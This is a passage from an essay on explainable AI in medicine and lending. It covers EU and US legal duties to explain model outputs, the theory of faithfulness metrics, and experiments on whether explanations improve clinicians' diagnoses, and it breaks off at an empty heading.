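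A good explanation helps a doctor make her own decision. But if the decision is really the doctor's, the patient loses the clearest claim under the GDPR to an explanation of the model. Article 15(1)(h) could support a wider duty to explain, because it requires the information "at least" for automated decisions, but the judgment in CK's case concerns only automated decisions.

Hospitals have another reason to keep a doctor involved. Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, including health data. The exceptions require suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A supplier of diagnostic software therefore has a weaker case than a supplier of credit scores when it tells buyers that the GDPR obliges them to explain every output.

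### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a human makes the final decision. Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, the features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires suppliers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, and override it.

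In a hospital, both articles require the explanation to serve the staff, not the patient. The articles' aim is close to the user-centred view, since a true account that nobody could interpret would not help with oversight. But neither article prescribes a method, so a supplier would be wrong to say that the Act requires SHAP or heat maps. A plain statement of how often the model is wrong about patients over 80 might help a hospital interpret an output more than either of those methods.

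Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision need not be solely automated, so this right could fill much of the gap that the GDPR leaves.

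Article 86 does little for most patients, however, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices usually count as high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I and an outside body has to assess them before sale. A diagnostic device's high-risk status therefore does not by itself give a patient whose doctor relied on it any right under Article 86.

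There are exceptions, because Annex III includes some uses in healthcare, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding on behalf of a public authority whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A model that helps a public hospital ration dialysis machines might fall under the second use if a court regarded rationing as a decision about eligibility.

| Use | Listed in | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Right under Article 86? |
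|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Diagnosis by a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No, unless the use is also in Annex III |

These dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, they were delayed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not in place on time. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026. It is less clear whether the delay also covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14. Either way, a hospital that buys an explanation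 tool in 2026 to comply with the AI Act is preparing for duties that won't apply to its diagnostic devices for well over a year.

### Possible changes to the GDPR

The right that CK established may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR among other laws. Two of the proposed changes concern explanations.

The first concerns access requests. Turki reports that a controller could resist a request by arguing that the person was using it for something other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers used such requests to learn how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this information. A study for the European Trade Union Institute concludes that workers would find it harder to repeat that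 success under the Commission's proposal.

The second proposed change concerns when a controller may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract. At present, an equally effective human alternative can weaken the claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. The right to an explanation would remain. If more decisions became fully automated, more people might qualify for an explanation, but a stricter rule on access requests could make it harder to get.

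The Council has softened at least some of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, found that the first Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft from June, still discusses the necessity test. On access requests, it seems to move towards a test of whether the controller can demonstrate an "abusive intention". That would be better for someone like CK, who wanted a phone contract but also had a good reason to ask how the company had used her data.

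Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and makes some uses of data for AI training easier. White doesn't mention Article 22, so it isn't safe to assume that the early draft's treatment of that article survived.

The position is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they adopt one, Articles 15 and 22 remain as they were when the court decided CK's case.

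### The American exemption for software that explains itself

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 15(1)(h), although lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. For clinical software, explanation can determine whether a product counts as a medical device.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

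1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

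Software that meets all four criteria does not need the FDA's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the January 2026 guidance as allowing more products to reach the market without that review. A supplier that explains enough may therefore save the time and cost of an application. The FDA also intends not to enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including the fourth.

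The FDA recommends that suppliers provide four kinds of information to meet it:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, why that information is relevant and how good its quality must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including their general approach, the data they used and the results of clinical studies
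- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

Most of this would not count as explainable AI in the technical sense. Much of it is what Edwards and Veale would call model-centric, since it describes the model's purpose, data and performance. It also resembles what Nyrup and Robinson's physicians needed to know when they asked whether a prediction model would work for their own patients. The FDA does think doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to a particular patient. But its examples are matching the patient to the criteria in a clinical guideline or comparing her with a reference database, not tracing a calculation through a neural network.

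One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software uses the age and daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It shows the doctor how the patient compares with similar people in its database and whether many days of data are missing. An example of unacceptable software, trained on 100,000 cases, uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest what to do after a mammogram. Its supplier doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or give enough detail about the training and testing data. The software also doesn't show which key variables influenced its recommendation.

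A feature attribution could supply those key variables. For the 34% patient, the supplier could show the admissions, the kidney result and her age, alongside evidence about how well the model predicts. If 14 points came from the hour of a blood test, an accurate display would have to show that too. But the FDA wants recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the doctor can understand, and few doctors would know how to interpret the hour.

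Even a well-explained readmission model might not escape regulation. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Under its guidance, the FDA accepts some software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. A program that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate also counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical, so the supplier of a 30-day prediction can't be sure whether it counts.

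Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so adding an explanation can't make it exempt. The supplier of software that puts a heat map on a chest X-ray must still follow the device rules, even if the heat map helps a radiologist or persuades a buyer.

The fourth criterion focuses on what the user, a doctor, can review, but it depends on what the supplier intends the software to make possible, not on whether doctors catch its mistakes. The FDA recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated advice and says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information. It recommends describing how well the algorithm performs but sets out no test of whether the key variables shown on screen match the model's calculation. On this point the FDA asks for less than the European judges, who required an account of the procedure "actually applied".

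The exemption also reverses the priorities of London and of Babic and colleagues, who put evidence ahead of explanations. A supplier that explains its software well enough can sell it without the FDA first reviewing the evidence that it works. The doctor should still receive a summary of the clinical studies, but she has to judge their quality herself.

Suppliers have found the exemption difficult to use. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the fourth criterion difficult for developers and describes the disclosures in the 2022 guidance as "virtually impossible to meet". Developers also had trouble telling how much they could keep secret while still giving doctors enough to review. A supplier that prefers to protect its methods can still sell the software if it accepts regulation as a device.

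## Whether faithfulness can be defined without a purpose

The FDA can do without a test of faithfulness, but someone who judges explanations only by the model needs one. The test must also give the same result whatever the explanation is for, because otherwise the judgment would depend on the explanation's purpose as well as on the model.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers most often test faithfulness by changing the inputs that an explanation names and watching the output. If admissions account for much of the invented patient's 34% risk, replacing her admissions with those of patients in general should lower the risk a lot.

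One measure of this type, called infidelity, compares the numbers in an attribution with how much the prediction changes when someone removes inputs. It averages the squared errors, so a lower score is better. For the hospital patient, removing the admissions lowers the predicted risk by 18 points (from 34% to 16%), removing the kidney result lowers it by 12, and removing her age lowers it by 2. The Shapley values of 14, 8 and 2 match only the last of these changes. A list of 18, 12 and 2 would match all three, although it adds up to 32 points when there are only 24 to share out.

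If the researchers remove two inputs at a time instead, the result reverses. The squared errors add up to 32 for the Shapley values and 64 for the other list. So which list is more faithful depends on which removals the researchers try, and neither choice is obviously neutral.

Removing an input, such as a patient's age, also means replacing it with another value, since every patient has an age. The replacement can produce a combination of values that no real patient could have, and the model's output for that combination may be a poor guide to its outputs for real patients. Some researchers retrain the model without the input, but then they are testing a different model.

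Another approach is to test whether an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do in new cases. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programs trained to play a survival game. One program looked for diamonds, another hoarded items and a third avoided attacking monsters. A language model explained a program's choice of action, and another used the explanation to make five predictions about what the program would do if the situation changed. The researchers then changed the situation and ran the program to check the predictions.

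With the best existing system, 20% of the predictions were right. Explanations from a language model with no special workflow did worse, at 14%, although they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Kim and colleagues raised the figure to 46% by having the language model check its draft against the program before giving its final answer. For example, if the model wrote in its draft that the program had made a pickaxe to get iron, it could remove the iron from the scene and see whether the program still made a pickaxe.

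This seems a good test, because each prediction can be checked against what the program actually does. But somebody still has to choose the new cases. Here they came from the explanation itself, so an explanation with a few simple claims could be tested on easier questions than one that described the program's whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is.

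### Sanity checks and disagreeing methods

At least one test of faithfulness can be run without specifying what the explanation is for. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and regenerated its heat maps. A map that hardly changes cannot describe what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed, but some other popular methods failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) cites a later controlled study in which methods favoured visually striking features, including some that had been absent from the model's training.

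Engineers, doctors and regulators all have reason to reject a map that fails this check. But passing it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and several different maps of the same X-ray can pass.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They then compared six methods on four datasets, and the methods often disagreed. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

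*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Two methods can also disagree and both be right if they are used to answer different questions. Even a single method can give different correct answers for the same model. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) found that a credit model's Shapley values differ depending on whether they explain the probability of default, a rescaled version of that probability or the yes-or-no decision. It recommends explaining whichever output the lender uses.

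### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose a simpler hospital model uses only a kidney reading. It predicts a risk of 10% at the baseline reading of 60 and 18% at the patient's reading of 120, so the attribution for the kidney reading is +8 percentage points. The doctor wants to know whether lowering the reading to 110 would lower the predicted risk. One model that fits these figures predicts a risk of 16% at 110, and another predicts 25%. The attribution is +8 in both because it compares only the predictions at 60 and 120.

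Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers attributions that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the entries share out the whole difference from the baseline, like the hospital patient's 24 points.
- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's entry depends on its own effect alone.

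SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich set, which neural networks easily satisfy. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in an input, the set then contains a model of each kind with the same attribution. Someone who has only the attribution and wants to tell the two apart is therefore limited by

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

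where sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other. A coin flip already reaches 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

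The paper's remedy is to decide what the user wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the network's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

This result shows only that people use attributions to answer questions that attributions don't address. It doesn't show that any attribution is false, so it weakens the model-centred view less than it seems to.

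Later work has extended these limits in two directions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that a faithful explanation can be trivial. They call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of the models that might have produced the prediction to leave a simpler set. (They measure the simplicity of a set by how badly its members can fit random noise.)

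If a recipient knows only that a model is some smooth function, being correctly told that a patient's risk would have been 18% with one admission instead of three doesn't let her infer anything about the risk with two. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are uninformative in this situation, and that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if the recipient also knows that the model is suitably simple, for example that its output changes slowly or its trees are shallow. A supplier could also guarantee that an explanation holds for all sufficiently similar patients. Informativeness can be defined without a purpose but requires a recipient, because how much an explanation adds depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

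The other extension concerns retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains, and free of ties. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a model that relies on the same inputs in the opposite order, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the two models. Some instability of this kind appeared in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

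Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which gives a stable ranking but reports ties between interchangeable inputs. This average doesn't tell a patient why this model gave her 34%, but it is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which inputs carry information about readmission. So whether stability is desirable also depends on what someone wants to know.

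### An input that matters only to the model

In all these cases the attribution gives too little information. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which the attribution is exactly correct about the model but still likely to mislead a doctor.

Suppose a disease adds 10 units to a blood marker, and half of the patients tested have it. The laboratory's machine also drifts, which adds the same amount to every reading that day. Reading A comes from the patient's blood, so it contains any disease signal plus the drift. Reading B comes from a blank sample and contains only the drift. The best model computes A minus B, which is 10 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one.

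If the drift averages 20 units, then A averages 25, B averages 20 and the model's output averages 5. For a model this simple, an input's Shapley value is the input minus its average, with the sign reversed for B because the model subtracts B. The table shows two sick patients whom the laboratory tested on different days.

| | Drift | A | B | Output | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
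| First patient | 28 | 38 | 28 | 10 | +13 | −8 |
| Second patient | 12 | 22 | 12 | 10 | −3 | +8 |

For the second patient, the explanation attributes the diagnosis to the blank sample, while her own blood counts against it. Both numbers are correct, but the blank sample has nothing to do with the disease, and a doctor who read a low B as a symptom would be badly wrong.

Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor. It improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input, though by itself it carries no information about the disease. Haufe and colleagues give a less obvious example than a blank sample, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to adjust for age, and an attribution may then make age look like a risk factor.

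LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can also give importance to suppressors. Tests that remove inputs don't expose the problem, because the model gets worse without B. An interpretable model wouldn't prevent it either, because readers can't tell from even a formula as simple as "A minus B" that B is only noise.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with what the model predicts. In their examples, a method called Pattern meets this condition, and it would give B no importance. That would suit a doctor looking for signs of the disease, but an engineer who deleted B on that basis would ruin the model's predictions. No single list of important inputs can serve both, and Haufe and colleagues conclude that there are several notions of a correct explanation, which depend on the use.

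A defender of the model-centred view can fairly reply that the doctor in this example asked about the disease instead of the model. But even the question "does the model's output depend on B?" has two good answers. The output changes if someone edits B in the patient's file, but if the machine drifts further, A and B rise together and the output stays the same.

It isn't clear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that their effect is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

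Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found a similar split within Shapley values. The software has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, drawing them either from people in general or from people who resemble the patient in the known inputs. In data on 25,535 people, a model that predicted death within five years did not use body mass index. Drawing from people in general gave body mass index no credit, but drawing from similar people gave it some, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use, such as waist circumference.

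Each option did better at one task. When Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants changing the inputs that an explanation ranked highest, following the first option's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the second option found more of the 40. They call the first option "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and think the first is right for most uses of explainable AI. This result fits the model-centred view, since the second option does better only when the model isn't the researcher's main interest.

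### Three measures with three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that measures can disagree even when everyone is asking about the model, which is a harder problem for the model-centred view. Their example is a model with four inputs that gives one case a score of 20. They compare three attributions on infidelity, with inputs removed one at a time, and on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use only the two inputs an attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only those two inputs remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls without them.

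| Attribution to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the model scores only 1 when given just that attribution's top two inputs. There is no measurement error, and the model, the case and the attributions are the same throughout.

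To find out where such measures part ways, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published ones in a common form with three components:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the researcher tries, such as deleting the top two or adding random noise.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good result for each comparison, such as a large fall in the score or an accurate prediction of the fall.
- **Aggregation:** how the researcher combines the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

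They then consider three reasons why the measures might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Or they might share a general idea that leaves some choices open, and make those choices differently.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for the last of these. All eight measures check an explanation against the model's outputs, which suggests a shared idea. But the rewritten versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so the measures differ in what they define, not just in how accurately they estimate it. More directly, a developer who reports that two inputs were important may mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Her list of inputs doesn't show which she means, and there is no definite claim to check until somebody decides. Shanklin and colleagues therefore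 call faithfulness "a common, incompletely specified relation" between a model and an explanation.

This seems right for attributions and lists of inputs, the only explanations the paper covers. A defender might look for a complete standard in mechanistic interpretability, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's internal steps layer by layer. The three measures could not conflict over a perfect explanation of that kind, because someone could use it to work out the result of every possible removal. But it would probably be too long for most recipients to use, like the full list of weights.

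### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on a case in which the law requires faithful explanations. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

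The US consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that this duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025 along with much other guidance, but the law and the official interpretation remain in force.

The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give their reasons. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time.

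Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. They group related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. They then compare the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant and use Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

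Someone has to choose the reference applicant, and the illustration in the proposal uses a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues think the lender should choose an applicant who only just qualified. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more from hearing how she missed the standard than from hearing how she differs from an excellent customer. The official interpretation also accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, though it allows other methods. In this case, the purpose of the notice settles fairly well which reference applicant to use.

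It doesn't settle what to do when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
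|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit agency had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that record.

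Ranking factors by the last column instead fails in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and she has both. Correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither any weight, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but that these purposes do not supply a rule to replace it. A lender that uses the Shapley ranking should explain why dividing joint effects among factors is the right way to choose principal reasons.

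### Does truth depend on the purpose?

A defender of the model-centred view can argue that the purpose of an explanation determines which facts about the model someone needs, but not whether those facts are true. In the same way, a building's height depends on whether the surveyor counts the mast, but each way of measuring has one correct answer, which the building determines. Removing the hospital patient's admissions lowers her risk by 18 points whoever is asking, and correcting the applicant's use of credit lowers her score by 4.

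This reading fits most of the evidence. Shanklin and colleagues themselves think that once someone has fixed the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation, the model determines how faithful an explanation is. The reading also protects users, because if truth varied with the purpose, a bank that wanted calm customers could call a false but reassuring explanation faithful.

But the defender then has to attach a precise claim to every explanation. "Admissions: +14" is neither true nor false until someone adds that it is a Shapley value measured against the average patient. Without that label, a developer can produce the explanation first and then look for a measure on which it does well. Haufe and colleagues note that developers could present their own methods as especially faithful this way. Once the label is attached, the claim can be checked without asking what it is for, though the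 doctor may still read +14 as the effect of removing the admissions.

Labels don't help when an explanation is only approximate. Almost every readable explanation is partly wrong about the model, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg asked for degrees of faithfulness. If one explanation of the 34% is off by 4 points on the admissions and another is off by 4 points on the kidneys, someone has to decide whether one error matters more than the other before comparing their faithfulness. The network's weights don't contain that decision. A doctor about to treat the kidneys has good reason to decide differently from an engineer checking the admissions data.

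The word "principal" in the American rule raises the same difficulty. The model determines how the applicant's score would change under any correction, and an auditor could verify every number in the table. But those numbers don't determine whether heavy use of credit was a principal reason for the refusal. The model-centred view therefore seems right that the truth of a fully stated claim about a model doesn't depend on its use, but it provides no basis for ranking two imperfect explanations unless we add a purpose.

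## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

In a hospital, an explanation is usually meant to help a doctor make a better decision about a patient. Researchers can test whether it does by showing doctors a model's advice with and without an explanation. In most recent experiments the benefit has been small or absent, and some explanations have made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice.

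### What to compare

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and 20 incorrectly. Three groups of doctors assess the same patients. One gets no help, one sees the model's diagnosis, and one sees the diagnosis with an explanation. The table gives invented figures for how many patients each group diagnoses correctly.

| | No AI | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
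| Model right (80 patients) | 58 | 70 | 74 |
| Model wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| All 100 patients | 70 | 78 | 80 |

The effect of an explanation is the difference between how well doctors perform when they get advice with it and when they get the same advice without it. Hullman and colleagues' behavioural value also measures this difference. A supplier could truthfully say that doctors were right 80% of the time with its explainable AI and 70% without it, even though 8 of those 10 percentage points came from the AI's diagnosis and only 2 from the explanation.

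Even the 2-point gain is a mixed result. With the explanation, doctors got four more patients right when the model was right and two fewer when it was wrong. They followed the model more often but became worse at telling its good advice from its bad. At these rates, the explanation would do more harm than good if the model were wrong about more than a third of patients. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that readers can tell whether the overall result would hold for a less accurate model.

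### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

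A count like this doesn't show how large the effects were. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, estimated their average size by pooling experiments from many fields, with 7,706 participants in the main comparison. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If participants' scores typically differed from the average by about 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about 1 point. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

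Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. In the experiments that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and could easily be due to chance. In those with a high risk, it was 0.28. Haag found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, so the overestimate seems to come from how some researchers ran their experiments. Most of the participants were not doctors, but the result is roughly what we would expect from Jackson and colleagues' count.

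In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and reported much more favourable results. Of the 34 studies that directly measured the effect on clinical decisions, they classed 23 as positive. But some of these compared AI with explanations to no AI. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, although the 0.8 points added by the heat map were not statistically significant. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and only eight of the 51 had a low risk of bias.

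Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) looked more broadly at how well people and AI work together, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though better than people alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

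### Skin conditions and brain scans

Results vary between experiments in ways the averages don't show. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The physicians suggested possible diagnoses for skin conditions, and the lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. The system showed its prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's written explanation. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the physicians did best with the prediction alone. The lay people improved with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI.

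Another skin experiment had a better result for explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the decisions 76 dermatologists made when they saw only a model's predictions with those they made when they also saw explanations. This is the right comparison for judging whether explanations help. With explanations, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and to recognising harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Individually, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

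Explanations may help most when doctors trust a model too little. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding on 50 head scans. They read every scan three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. The annotations made them less likely to ignore correct advice, and they performed better, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

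*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. The figure covers only correct advice, but a fifth of the advice in the trial was wrong. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure also includes the effect of the advice itself, though a supplier could easily present it as the effect of the annotations alone.

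### A language model that shows its reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, which looks more like a colleague's explanation than a heat map does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw answers from GPT-4, which was an old model by then. These answers were either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

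Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. But GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, so some of the gain may come from better advice. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. In cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format was likely to matter most.

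Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 make this doubtful:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Followed plain diagnosis | Followed diagnosis with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Right | Incorrect | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | No such cases |
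| Wrong | Incorrect | 30.6% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, but they followed right diagnoses more often with it, particularly when the explanation was incorrect. The cases in each row differ between the two formats, so small differences mean little. Still, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept right diagnoses, and it did so about equally well whether or not it was sound.

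Showing radiologists GPT-4's reasoning was much safer than showing them its list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses may stop doctors from thinking of others.

### When the advice is wrong

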